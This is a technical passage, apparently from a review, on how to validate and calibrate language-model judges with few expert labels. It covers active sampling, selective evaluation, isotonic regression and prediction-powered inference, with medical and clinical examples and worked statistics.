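A model can insert a wrong dose into an example on request, but poor empathy or weak diagnostic reasoning is harder to insert deliberately. For such qualities, *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among leading models as the label. The paper presents a simulated psychiatric clinic in which models interview simulated patients based on real records, then write notes, make diagnoses and propose treatments. Five judges based on Qwen3-8B, together called MentalEval, score this work from 1 to 5 on empathy, interviewing, notes, diagnostic reasoning and treatment.

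To produce training data, 20 models each handled 200 cases three times. Five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the results using rubrics from experts and explained their scores. If enough of them gave the same score, their explanations became examples for supervised fine-tuning. This produced 45,236 examples without any expert labels. Very high and very low scores were rare, so the researchers also had some texts rewritten to be better or worse, and kept the rewrites whose new scores the five models confirmed.

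Clinicians saw only the items on which the models disagreed. For each item, they picked the evaluation that best fitted the case. The researchers then paired evaluations that gave the same score as the chosen one with evaluations that gave a different score, which produced 3,823 pairs for preference optimization. Five evaluations of one item can form four or six such pairs, so if the researchers used all of them, the clinicians made only about 640 to 960 choices.

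The table shows the judges' average agreement with experts on 200 items from 40 new cases.

| Stage of training | Weighted kappa | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.759 | 36% |
| After fine-tuning on agreed scores | 0.879 | 64% |
| After learning from clinicians' choices | 0.944 | 79% |

The clinicians' choices clearly helped, but the test was easy. Yang and colleagues kept only items to which all three experts gave the same score. Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists often disagree about such qualities, so the test probably left out many of the difficult cases. Individual crowdworkers with no specialist training reached a kappa of 0.904 with the experts, against 0.926 for MentalEval in the same comparison, so the test can't show that a judge has learned specialist judgment.

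Yang and colleagues also conclude that general-purpose judges are too unreliable for this work. But the figures they give for such a judge are identical to those for untrained Qwen3-8B on empathy, which makes them weak evidence of how well a leading model would do.

The main weakness of the method is that no clinician checks the items on which the models agree. Suppose five judges each get 20% of items wrong, and four must agree for an item to enter the training set. If their errors are independent, four or more will be wrong together on less than 1% of items. But if half of each judge's errors come from a gap that all five share, they will all be wrong together on 10% of items, and the filter will accept those items whenever they make the same mistake.

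A shared preference of this kind may explain why MentalEval gave human experts an average of 1.22 out of 5 for empathy, lower than any model in the published comparison. The clinicians may have been brusque in a text chat with a simulated patient, but the judges may also have learned to reward the explicit sympathy that models tend to write. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it contained only responses written by models.

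Clinicians could also score a random sample of the agreed items, a safeguard that would take little extra work. If they found no errors in 100 items, the true error rate would probably be below about 3%.

### Later evidence as a teacher

Later events can show whether a judgment was right. A research proposal has no results when a reviewer reads it, but a few years later there may be experiments, citations and follow-up studies. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such evidence to train a judge of quantum computing proposals. The judge never receives this evidence as input, since it wouldn't be available for a new proposal.

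The method, Privileged Hindsight Distillation, leaves the model's weights unchanged and revises the written rubric, rules and notes that it works from. Each round has four steps:

1. The judge assesses proposals using only what was known when they were written.
2. A second model compares these assessments with reference answers and collects the largest errors.
3. A teacher model looks at the later evidence, works out why the judge went wrong and proposes a change to its instructions.
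4. Another check rejects any change that reveals later events. The rest have to improve results on proposals that did not prompt the change.

For example, the judge often gave new combinations of known methods the top novelty score of 3. The teacher added a rule reserving that score for a new basic method or formal object. With the revised instructions, the judge corrected the novelty score of one proposal outside the training set from 3 to 2, but it also lowered a generality score that had been correct. Across the test set, the average error fell from 0.216 to 0.183 on a scale from 0 to 3.

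Those errors are measured against answers from language models, not scientists. Models that could see the later evidence produced the reference scores, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash voted on which of two proposals was better. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that these are not independent human labels. If all three models overvalue highly cited work, the judge will learn to do the same, and its measured accuracy will rise.

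An experiment with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, separates the effect of hindsight from the effect of revising the instructions. The average error was 0.292 with no revision, 0.242 when the teacher saw only the proposals, and 0.233 when it also saw the later evidence, so hindsight improved the scoring only slightly. When the model chose between proposals, its accuracy was 53.3% without hindsight and 66.7% with it. But all the published accuracies on this task correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 30, and if the test had 30 pairs, the difference was only four pairs.

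Seven quantum researchers provided a more independent test. Each compared 15 pairs of proposals to teach the judge their preferences and another 10 to test it. Accuracy, weighted by the researchers' confidence, was 0.693 for the full method and 0.670 without hindsight distillation. With 70 test pairs, that gap amounts to less than two pairs. The judge trained with hindsight scored 0.680 before it had seen any of a researcher's own choices, so later evidence may reduce the number of expert labels needed when a team starts with none.

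The full method also scored much higher than GPT-5.5 prompted with the same 15 choices, which scored 0.479. Part of that lead may come from the scoring rule, which required a judge to pick the same proposal in both orders. The method compares numerical scores, so it always does this. It would get about 0.5 by guessing, while a judge that guessed separately for each order would get about 0.25.

Later evidence also has limitations. The researchers had a model reconstruct the proposals from finished papers, so the training data contained no projects abandoned before publication. A judge trained this way has little chance to learn what a hopeless proposal looks like. Citations also partly reflect fashion, and the judge may have learned during its original training how a famous paper turned out.

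The approach is more promising where later evidence can show whether an output was correct, without relying on another model's opinion. For instance, a biopsy can show that an earlier scan report missed a tumour, even if every radiologist and judge model had accepted the report.

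## Which cases should the experts label?

A hospital with 5,000 model-written letters and money for 100 expert labels has to choose which letters the experts read. If the labels are meant to improve a judge model, the team mainly needs cases that the judge gets wrong. Labels for measuring the judge should come from cases that represent its normal work, because a set full of its errors would make it look worse than it is.

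| Selection method | Which cases experts label | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any, with equal probability | Testing | Finds few rare faults |
| Stratified | Some from each group, such as each specialty or each score the judge gives | Testing | Helps only if error rates differ between groups |
| Uncertainty-based | Those on which one judge changes its verdict between runs | Tuning | Misses errors the judge makes every time |
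| Disagreement-based | Those on which several judges differ | Tuning | Misses errors the judges share |
| Diversity-based | Those that differ most from one another | Tuning and small test sets | Takes no account of risk |

### Measuring uncertainty and variety

A simple measure of uncertainty is vote entropy. The team runs the judge several times on the same output and calculates

H = −Σ p_k × log₂ p_k

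where p_k is the share of runs that gave verdict k. For a pass-or-fail judge, ten identical verdicts give an entropy of 0, a 9–1 split gives 0.47, a 7–3 split gives 0.88 and a 5–5 split gives 1. Experts then label the outputs with the highest entropy. Disagreement-based selection can use the same formula, with one vote from each of several judges. For scores on a scale, variance is a better measure, because entropy treats a split between 1 and 5 the same as a split between 4 and 5.

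With only a few runs, an uncertain case can look certain. If a judge fails an output in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all be passes, but only a 12% chance that 20 will. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran judges 50 times per question, reports that the reliability gained from extra runs tails off after about 20.

For variety, the usual method is clustering:

1. A small language model turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
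2. An algorithm such as k-means sorts the outputs into as many clusters as there are labels to spend.
3. Experts label the output closest to the centre of each cluster.

Choosing cases from different clusters keeps experts from labeling ten nearly identical letters. But two letters that differ only in a drug's dose will probably fall into the same cluster, even if one of the doses is fatal.

Some models also report a probability for each possible verdict, which can replace repeated runs. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to choose which documents people should label as relevant or irrelevant to a query, in collections used to test search engines. Its method, LARA, picks the document with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

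Raw probabilities can be badly wrong, so LARA also uses the human labels to learn how often the model is right at each probability. Suppose the model gives a group of documents an 80% chance of being relevant. The margin is 0.6, which looks large enough to trust the model's label. If people find that only half of such documents are relevant, the true margin is 0 and people should label those documents first. Once the budget runs out, the corrected model labels the remaining documents.

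LARA outperformed the alternatives at almost every budget on four collections, one of them about COVID-19. The smallest collection had about 60,000 query-document pairs, so labelling just 1% of it takes about 600 labels. A correction learned from 50 or 100 expert labels would be much rougher.

### Improving a prompt from no labels

Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined uncertainty with diversity to select cases in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*. They were building a judge for a health-coaching chatbot, and only people with a coaching background could check its scores. Their method starts with a basic prompt and no labels. In each round, it selects a small batch of cases for people to score. A language model then compares the judge's scores with the human ones, describes what is wrong with the prompt and rewrites it.

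The uncertainty of a case, U(x), is the variance of the judge's scores across four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, plus the variance across five paraphrases of the case. The diversity of a batch, H, is the entropy of its spread over five clusters, so it is highest when every cluster is equally represented. The method gives each case a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 and maximizes

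λ × Σ w(x) × U(x) + (1 − λ) × H

where λ sets the balance between uncertainty and diversity. The weights can add up to no more than the batch size, and each cluster must receive a minimum share. Allowing fractional weights makes the problem convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights without trying every possible batch. People then label the cases with the largest weights.

Zhen and colleagues tested this on the coaching data and on SummEval, a public set of machine-written summaries with human scores. They used 60% of each dataset for tuning and 40% for testing. After five rounds, with 16% of the tuning cases labelled, the judge's error was about as low as random or density-based selection achieved with 32% to 50% labelled. The methods' error rates converged in later rounds. In some experiments the error rose again as the prompt became too closely fitted to the labelled cases,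 so the researchers recommend stopping early.

The method reduces the number of labels needed for tuning, but not for testing. For every 100 cases in a dataset, it needed about 10 labels for tuning, compared with 19 to 30 for the alternatives, and every method needed another 40 for testing. In total, it needed 16% to 29% fewer labels than the alternatives. The percentage reduction would be larger with a smaller test set.

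It is also unclear how much the uncertainty scores contributed. The paper defines them as variances, but its pseudocode generates them at random, which may be only a placeholder. If the experiments also used random scores, the whole gain came from diversity, and a team could skip the repeated judge runs. Testing each part of the method separately would have settled this.

### How many labels does it take to test a judge?

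For the intraclass correlation (ICC) between one judge and one expert, a standard approximation gives

standard error ≈ (1 − ICC²) / √n

where n is the number of randomly chosen cases. If the true ICC is 0.7, 25 cases give a 95% margin of error of about 0.20, 100 cases give 0.10 and 400 give 0.05. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, which is why researchers have looked for better samples.

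Unell, Dullerud and colleagues (2025), in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, derived an upper bound on the number of labels needed to bring the estimated ICC within a chosen distance of the true one. Their formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for a four-point risk scale on which most outputs are safe. They also compared seven ways of choosing cases on four datasets, including the physicians' grades from MedVAL. Clustering worked best, improving the estimate by up to 31% when few cases were labelled, according to their poster. The abstract gives a maximum of 41% across all methods. Both figures are best cases, so typical gains would be smaller.

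A follow-up paper, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), instead uses other judge models to choose the cases. These models score every case, so the team can calculate how well its own judge agrees with them on the full set. The method then draws 20 random samples of the size the labeling budget allows. Experts label only the sample on which agreement between the judges is closest to the full-set figure.

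Across 15 sets of human ratings, this reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random sampling, which needed about 50% more labels to do equally well. On MedVAL, 25 labels gave as accurate an estimate as 50 randomly sampled ones. At five minutes per label, that saves $1,042 at the $500 an hour the researchers assume for an expert, or $625 at the $300 an hour that Croxford and colleagues assumed for a physician.

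But the experiments repeated the validation 40 times, while a team validates its judge only once. In a single attempt, Metric Match gave a more accurate estimate than random sampling only 53.8% of the time. With 50 labels, it did so less than half the time on two of the four agreement measures. Its average error was still lower, so the method probably works by avoiding very unrepresentative samples. That protection is useful to a team with 10 or 20 labels but adds little at 50.

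Stratified sampling can save more labelling, at least for some measures. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to divide search results into groups before people check a judge's labels. The best single feature to group by was the judge's own label, because judges make more mistakes with some labels than with others. For one judge, estimating its average error to within 0.05 took 246 human labels instead of 1,045. The largest saving in the study was about 85%, but on one collection, grouping by the judge's label alone saved only 12% to 29%.

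Stratifying sometimes worked worse than random sampling for estimating Cohen's kappa. On a collection where the judges called more than 85% of documents irrelevant, it needed more labels and was less accurate. One judge's true kappa was 0.211, but the stratified estimates with three groups averaged 0.130, well outside the intended margin of 0.05. A medical judge that passes most outputs would produce groups just as unequal, so this method is risky for a team that wants to report kappa.

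### Errors on which every vote agrees

Uncertainty-based selection works only if the judge's verdicts vary between runs when it is wrong. In an invented example, a team runs a judge several times on each of 100 cases, and experts would find 15 errors if they checked them all.

| | Split votes | Unanimous votes | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Judge's errors | 6 | 9 | 15 |
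| Error rate | 30% | 11% | 15% |

Labelling the 20 split cases finds 6 of the 15 errors, while labelling 20 random cases would find only about three. But the team would miss the other nine errors and might wrongly conclude that unanimous verdicts are reliable. If it used the 20 split cases as a test set, it would also estimate the judge's error rate at 30%, twice the true rate.

Real data can look much like this. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about finance, mostly from professional exams, and then repeated them with changes such as new wording or reordered options. About 10% of the results were inconsistent, and these contained 40% of the errors. The other 1,213 of the 2,014 errors were among the consistent results. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the proportions may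 differ for judges.

The signal may also weaken as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found only a weak to moderate rank correlation (0.20 to 0.59) between a model's agreement with itself and whether it was right. Self-agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that model gave highly consistent answers 77% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

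Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. That result is for one dataset of general language tasks, but there is similar evidence from medicine. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges repeated 55.8% of another judge's wrong verdicts on HealthBench, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. On other tasks, the paper examines 84 errors that a judge made with high confidence. The median verdict of the three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

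Some labels must therefore come from a random draw that includes unanimous cases. In the invented example, a team could label ten random split cases and ten random unanimous ones. It would find about four errors on average, more than with 20 fully random labels, and might also find errors that the judge makes every time. The team can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group by its share of all cases.

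*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) did something similar with 16 cases, four from each of four groups, including cases on which both judges agreed. A clinician reviewed them without seeing the judges' labels, and the clinician's labels agreed well with the judges' (kappa 0.81). But in one case, both judges had read the model's advice as telling the patient to seek care within 24 to 48 hours, while the clinician thought the model had avoided giving a clear recommendation when the patient needed an urgent one. Selecting only cases on which the judges disagreed would have missed this one. The sample is too small to show how common this problem is.

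### Extra judge runs don't replace expert labels

A team also has to decide how many times to run the judge on each case, and research on this question can look like research on choosing expert labels. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide a fixed number of judge queries among cases. After a few runs on every case, their algorithm repeatedly queries the case with the largest value of

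estimated variance of the judge's scores / number of queries so far

A case that always receives the same score soon stops using the query budget, while a case whose scores jump between 1 and 5 gets many more queries.

They tested the algorithm on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses and measured the largest error on any pair. With 50,000 queries, its error was smaller than that of 100,000 evenly spread queries in four of eight comparisons and somewhat larger in the other four, so it needs roughly half as many queries for similar accuracy. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and reliabilities.

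The "error" here is the distance from the judge's own long-run average score, not from an expert's score. If the judge gives a dangerous answer 4.8 out of 5 on average and a pharmacist would give it 1, more queries will only estimate the 4.8 more precisely. Removing this noise can still improve a judge's correlation with people, as it did in the study. But a case with unanimous votes needs few further queries, even though an expert label could show that the judge is wrong about it and more queries could not.

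### Why rare, severe faults need extra labels

Random sampling represents common cases well, but it finds few of the severe errors that matter most. If 2% of outputs contain a severe error, a random sample of 100 will include two on average and none 13% of the time. Finding 30, still a small number for estimating recall, would take about 1,500 labels.

A team can find more severe errors by oversampling the outputs most likely to contain them. In a hospital, these might be letters that mention blood thinners, doses for children or kidney disease. Suppose this filter selects a fifth of all outputs and captures 80% of the severe errors. Severe errors would then make up 8% of the selected outputs, so 100 labels would find about eight, instead of the two expected from a random sample. The other outputs would still have a severe error rate of 0.5%, and the filter might miss a whole type of error,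 so some labels should go to them as well.

A filter can be very simple. For MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues wanted plenty of wrong answers, so they filled 80% of the benchmark with questions for which none of the five models had reproduced the reference answer word for word. This took no expert time, but it probably made the models' accuracy on the benchmark, 17.8% to 66.0%, lower than it would be on the full collection of 26,598 questions.

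Asking a model to predict which cases need an expert is riskier. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, used a model to predict how much editing each translated case would need. The predictions matched the first physician's view on 48 of 79 conversations and 33 of 79 rubrics. The study used them to draw a varied sample, but physicians still reviewed every case in it. Two physicians agreed on only 48 of 80 conversations and 43 of 80 rubrics, so no model could have matched both on every case. Predictions this rough can help decide how many cases of each kind to sample, but not which cases an expert can skip.

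### Passing doubtful cases to an expert

After the judge is deployed, the team can also use its confidence to divide up the cases. The judge decides those where its confidence is above a threshold, and an expert decides the rest. The team needs a separate measure of confidence for this, because it can't rely on telling the judge to decline difficult cases. Most of the judges in MedQADE almost never declined them.

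Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold in a way that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. They call the approach selective evaluation:

1. People label a random set of cases, which serves as the calibration set.
2. Starting with a strict threshold, the team counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that clear it. From this it calculates an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate.
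3. The team lowers the threshold in small steps and keeps the last one before the limit exceeds the maximum disagreement it will accept.

If the team accepts 10% disagreement and uses a 90% confidence limit, there is at least a 90% chance that the judge will agree with people on 90% or more of the cases it decides.

The researchers developed Simulated Annotators to measure the judge's confidence. They show the judge about five examples of one person's choices and record the probability it gives each verdict. They repeat this with examples from up to five people and average the probabilities. The final verdict is the one with the highest average, and that average is the confidence. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

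With GPT-4-turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. The gap also fell to 0.113 when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement came from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating real people. Teams that have only one expert's labels could therefore still get most of the benefit.

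The table shows how many Chatbot Arena cases the judges could decide. In Chatbot Arena, users choose between two chatbot answers. The system tried two cheaper models before GPT-4-turbo. In the last column, the calibration cases came from different chatbots than the test cases.

| Target agreement | Decided by the judges | Decided by the judges, new chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.1% | 72.1% |
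| 85% | 63.2% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 48.1% | 31.8% |

When GPT-4 decided every case, it agreed with users about 78% of the time. The system met its target in about 90% of trials, as guaranteed, even with new chatbots. But at the 90% target, people would still have to decide more than half of the cases. The cases the judges left undecided were also harder for people, who agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on them, compared with 90.2% on the rest.

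These results come from everyday questions and calibration sets of about 400 to 500 labels. A small expert budget can support the same guarantee, but only if the judge rarely disagrees with the expert. To show at 90% confidence that disagreement is below 10%, a team needs 22 labelled cases above the threshold if the judge and the expert never disagree, and 91 if they disagree five times. If 60% of cases clear the threshold, the team must label about 150 cases to get 91 above it. The team must draw all of them at random, because the guarantee fails if cases are chosen for being difficult.

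Routing can't catch errors the judge makes with full confidence. In the split-vote example, sending the 20 split cases to an expert leaves nine errors among the 80 cases the judge decides, or 89% agreement. A team that wanted 90% agreement could not reach it by raising the threshold, because the votes on those 80 cases are already unanimous. With enough labels, the procedure in *Trust or Escalate* would probably detect this and not allow the judge to decide alone.

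The guarantee also counts all disagreements equally, so a judge could meet a 90% target while missing every fatal dose, if such doses were rare. A hospital should send every case that could contain a fault this serious to an expert, however confident the judge is.

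## How can a few expert labels correct a judge's scores?

A judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient can still be useful if a team measures its error on some labelled outputs and corrects for it. The right correction depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to send one letter needs a better score for that letter, while one choosing between two models needs a better average for each. Mistakes on individual letters affect those averages only if they don't cancel out.

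The team can make both corrections in the 100-output example, where the judge passed 80 outputs and the expert passed 71. The expert passed 68 of the 80 outputs that the judge passed and 3 of the 20 that it failed. The team can therefore treat a pass from this judge as an 85% chance that the expert would pass the output, and a fail as a 15% chance. These probabilities show how reliable a single verdict is, but not which of the judge's passes are wrong. To correct the average, the team only needs to know that the judge's pass rate is nine points too high.

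### Correcting each score

Isotonic regression does the same for judges that score on a scale. It replaces each judge score with the average expert score for the outputs that received it, under the rule that a higher judge score never gets a lower corrected score. Where the averages break this rule, the method merges neighbouring judge scores and gives them the average expert score across all their outputs. The table shows this for 50 invented outputs.

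| Judge's score | Labelled outputs | Experts' average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The method can correct a judge that is too harsh in only one part of the scale, because it assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve. But each step of the curve needs its own labels. Here, the corrected score of 4.4 is based on five outputs.

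In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) used isotonic regression to correct the scores of a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Panels of two physicians wrote their own diagnoses for 300 patients in South African public hospitals. They then scored 330 other diagnoses of these patients from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Language models had written 300 of these diagnoses, and the treating doctors had written 30. The jury scored the same 330 diagnoses and could see the panel's diagnosis and reasoning. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each jury model and quality, and later applied the curves to 3,034 diagnoses.

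Before calibration, the jury's scores were 0.9 to 1.3 points too low on average, but they ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the panels did, with Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.68. The next table shows the jury's typical error (root mean square) in points. The "constant" column, calculated from the published figures, shows the error that would remain if the researchers had added the average shortfall to every score.

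| Quality | Average shortfall | Error before | Error with a constant added | Error after isotonic regression | Weighted kappa, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.44, 0.54 |
| Differential diagnosis (other possible causes) | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 0.22, 0.39 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.40, 0.50 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 0.33, 0.36 |

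Calibration clearly helped, but nearly all of the improvement came from raising the scores, and very little from the shape of the curve. A team can estimate how far to raise scores with few labels: 30 would have been enough to estimate the shortfall on diagnosis to within about 0.4 points, while the full 330 gave a margin of about 0.1. Calibration hardly changed the ranking of the diagnoses, so the jury remained only moderately good at telling safe diagnoses from dangerous ones.

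Second panels of physicians re-scored 30 of the model-written diagnoses with the same information as the jury. Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the calibrated jury matches or outperforms these panels on every measure. The comparison of error sizes is somewhat unfair to the second panels because only the jury's scores were calibrated, which fitted them to the first panels' standard and pulled them towards the middle of the scale, where large errors are rarer. Rank correlation is a fairer test because calibration barely affects it, and the jury's was also higher, by 0.12 to 0.38 across the four qualities. The size of this lead is uncertain with only 30 diagnoses.

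The pull towards the middle also affects any rule based on a cut-off. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the companion paper, explains that calibration compresses the range because it raises the scores while the maximum stays at 5. A hospital that blocks every diagnosis with a safety score of 2 or less would therefore block fewer after calibration unless it also raised the cut-off. The same paper notes that calibration makes the average error zero by construction. This is not evidence of quality, since a judge that gave every diagnosis the panels' average score would also have an average error of zero.

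### Severe errors

An average error of about a point can hide a few very dangerous ones. Rouillard and colleagues therefore looked at diagnoses that the first panel had given a safety score of 1 or 2, and counted a severe error when another rater scored the diagnosis at least three points higher. The severe error rate was 4.2% for the jury and 16.7% for the second panels.

These percentages correspond to 4 of about 95 harmful diagnoses for the jury, but only 2 of 12 for the second panels. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 10% for the jury and 5% to 45% for the second panels. The researchers calculated a 96.3% probability that the jury's rate is lower. This is fairly strong evidence of a difference, but very weak evidence that the jury is four times safer.

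The 4.2% figure also comes from the jury's scores before calibration. A judge that scores everything low will seldom rate a dangerous diagnosis as safe. Calibration raised the safety scores by nearly a point on average, so it may also have increased the number of severe errors. Anyone who plans to use the calibrated scores should count those errors again.

A better model wouldn't fix some of the errors. In one case, the panel wanted different treatment for a stroke because the patient was young, but the jury hadn't been given the patient's age. In another, the panel marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. The three models also tended to make the same errors. Of the eight severe errors that any of them made, five were common to at least two. The jury's rate of severe errors was no better than that of o3 alone, at 3.2%.

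*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that a team with several judges should usually keep the weak ones. The team can use labels to estimate how far to trust each judge, and can reverse the vote of a judge that is wrong more often than right. On four general benchmarks with known answers, calibrating the full panel gave better probabilities than calibrating only the five most accurate judges, but the practical difference was tiny. On one benchmark the loss fell from 0.013 to 0.006, meaning the typical probability assigned to the right answer rose from 98.7% to 99.4%. Specialist judges are far less accurate than this, so the result may not carry over to them.

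### Correcting an average

A team that wants to know what share of outputs an expert would pass can avoid correcting individual scores altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of a model's predictions. Let Y be the expert's score for an output and f the judge's. Since Y = f + (Y − f), the average of Y over all outputs equals the average of f plus the average of Y − f. The judge can supply the average of f cheaply from thousands of outputs, and the labelled outputs supply an estimate of the average difference:

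corrected average = mean of f on N unlabelled outputs + mean of (Y − f) on n labelled outputs

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the bias enters the two terms with opposite signs. The two sets of outputs are separate, so their variances add:

standard error = √[variance of (Y − f) / n + variance of f / N]

Suppose the judge from the 100-output example passes 82% of 1,000 further outputs. Its pass rate was nine points too high on the labelled outputs, so the corrected rate is 82 − 9 = 73%. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the expert's label minus the judge's verdict, Y − f, is +1 for 3 of the labelled outputs, −1 for 12 and 0 for 85, which gives a variance of 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142. The variance of the judge's verdicts on the further outputs is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. The standard error of the corrected rate is therefore √(0.142/100 + 0.148/1,000), or about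 4.0 points.

With the expert labels alone, the estimate would be 71% and the standard error √(0.71 × 0.29/100), or 4.5 points. A team would need about 130 labels to reach 4.0 points without the judge, so 1,000 verdicts from a judge that is 85% accurate make 100 labels worth about 130. At the $50 per label and 5 cents per verdict in the study by Croxford and colleagues, the judge saves about $1,500 of expert time for about $55. Running it on many more outputs would add little, since even an unlimited number would make the 100 labels worth only about 145. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreements between the judge and the expert.

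| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82% | 1.2 points | None, because the bias remains |
| Expert labels alone | 71% | 4.5 points | 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73% | 4.0 points | About 130 |
| The same, with a tuned weight | 72% | 3.7 points | About 150 |

The last row uses an improvement from *PPI++* (2023). Plain prediction-powered inference can be worse than ignoring the judge, because an inaccurate judge adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* multiplies f by a weight λ in both terms. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. The labelled data determine the best value in between, which is about 0.64 in the example.

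The weight is particularly useful in specialist work, where agreement is often low. Physicians passed 77% of HealthBench judgments and disagreed on 22.5%. If one physician served as the judge and another as the expert, with equal pass rates, the variance of the difference between their verdicts would be 0.225, while the variance of the expert's own verdicts would be 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. The plain method would therefore give a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone, even with a physician in place of the judge model.

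The formula can also understate uncertainty when the labelled sample is very small. If the judge and the expert happen to agree on all 20 labelled outputs, the estimated variance of Y − f is zero and the formula gives a tiny standard error, even though the true rate of disagreement could easily be 10%.

Another approach works from the judge's error rates. In the example, the judge passed 68 of the 71 outputs that the expert passed (95.8%) and 12 of the 29 that the expert failed (41.4%). The true pass rate p that would lead this judge to pass 82% of new outputs solves

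0.82 = 0.958 × p + 0.414 × (1 − p)

which gives about 75%. This correction still works if the new outputs are better or worse overall, provided that the judge's two error rates stay the same. But the 41.4% comes from only 29 outputs, and the standard error is about 5.8 points, worse than with the expert labels alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into a fuller statistical model and can let them differ between regions of the output space.

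### Labelling doubtful outputs more often

Random labels spend a lot of expert time on outputs that the judge gets right. Active statistical inference instead gives each output its own probability of selection, πᵢ, which is higher if the judge is uncertain about it. After a random draw with these probabilities, the estimate is

corrected average = mean over all outputs of [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ / πᵢ]

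where ξᵢ is 1 if an expert labelled output i and 0 otherwise. An output with a 20% chance of selection counts five times in the correction, since on average four others like it go unlabelled. This weighting removes the distortion that would otherwise come from a test set full of doubtful cases. The most efficient probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on each kind of output.

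The method saves many labels only if the uncertainty measure sharply separates good verdicts from bad ones. In the split-vote example, the judge was wrong on 30% of the split cases and 11% of the unanimous ones. The best probabilities would give the split cases 29% of the labels instead of 20%, but the team would need only about 5% fewer labels for the same precision. If the judge were wrong on 50% of split cases and 1% of unanimous ones, the team would need less than half as many labels.

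A simulation in *Uncertainty scores available*, a guide to the glide-py software library, shows a similarly modest gain. A judge checks 2,200 conversations for false statements and finds them in 4.7%, while the true rate is 10%. The estimate from 183 human labels alone, sampled according to the judge's uncertainty, is 7.5%. Adding the judge's verdicts moves it to 8.8% and makes it as precise as an estimate from 208 human labels alone. The confidence interval narrows only from 7.6 percentage points to 7.1, although the guide says it shrinks "by a large amount". The uncertainty scores in this example barely varied, so each conversation's chance of being labelled was between 7.9% and 10.1%.

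Giving an output a very low chance of selection for expert labeling is risky. Suppose an output has a 1% chance because the judge seems certain, but it is selected and the expert finds the judge wrong. This error counts 100 times, which moves the estimated pass rate for a set of 1,000 outputs by ten points. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but a team makes it only once, so every output should keep a reasonable chance of selection.

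### How many labels to buy

Active inference leaves open how to divide the money between experts and judges. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the division that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget. If every output has the same chance of an expert label, the best rate is

rate = √[(cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × E / (V − E)]

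where E is the average squared difference between the judge and the expert, and V is the variance of the expert's scores. As E approaches V, the formula reaches 1, and the team should label everything and drop the judge.

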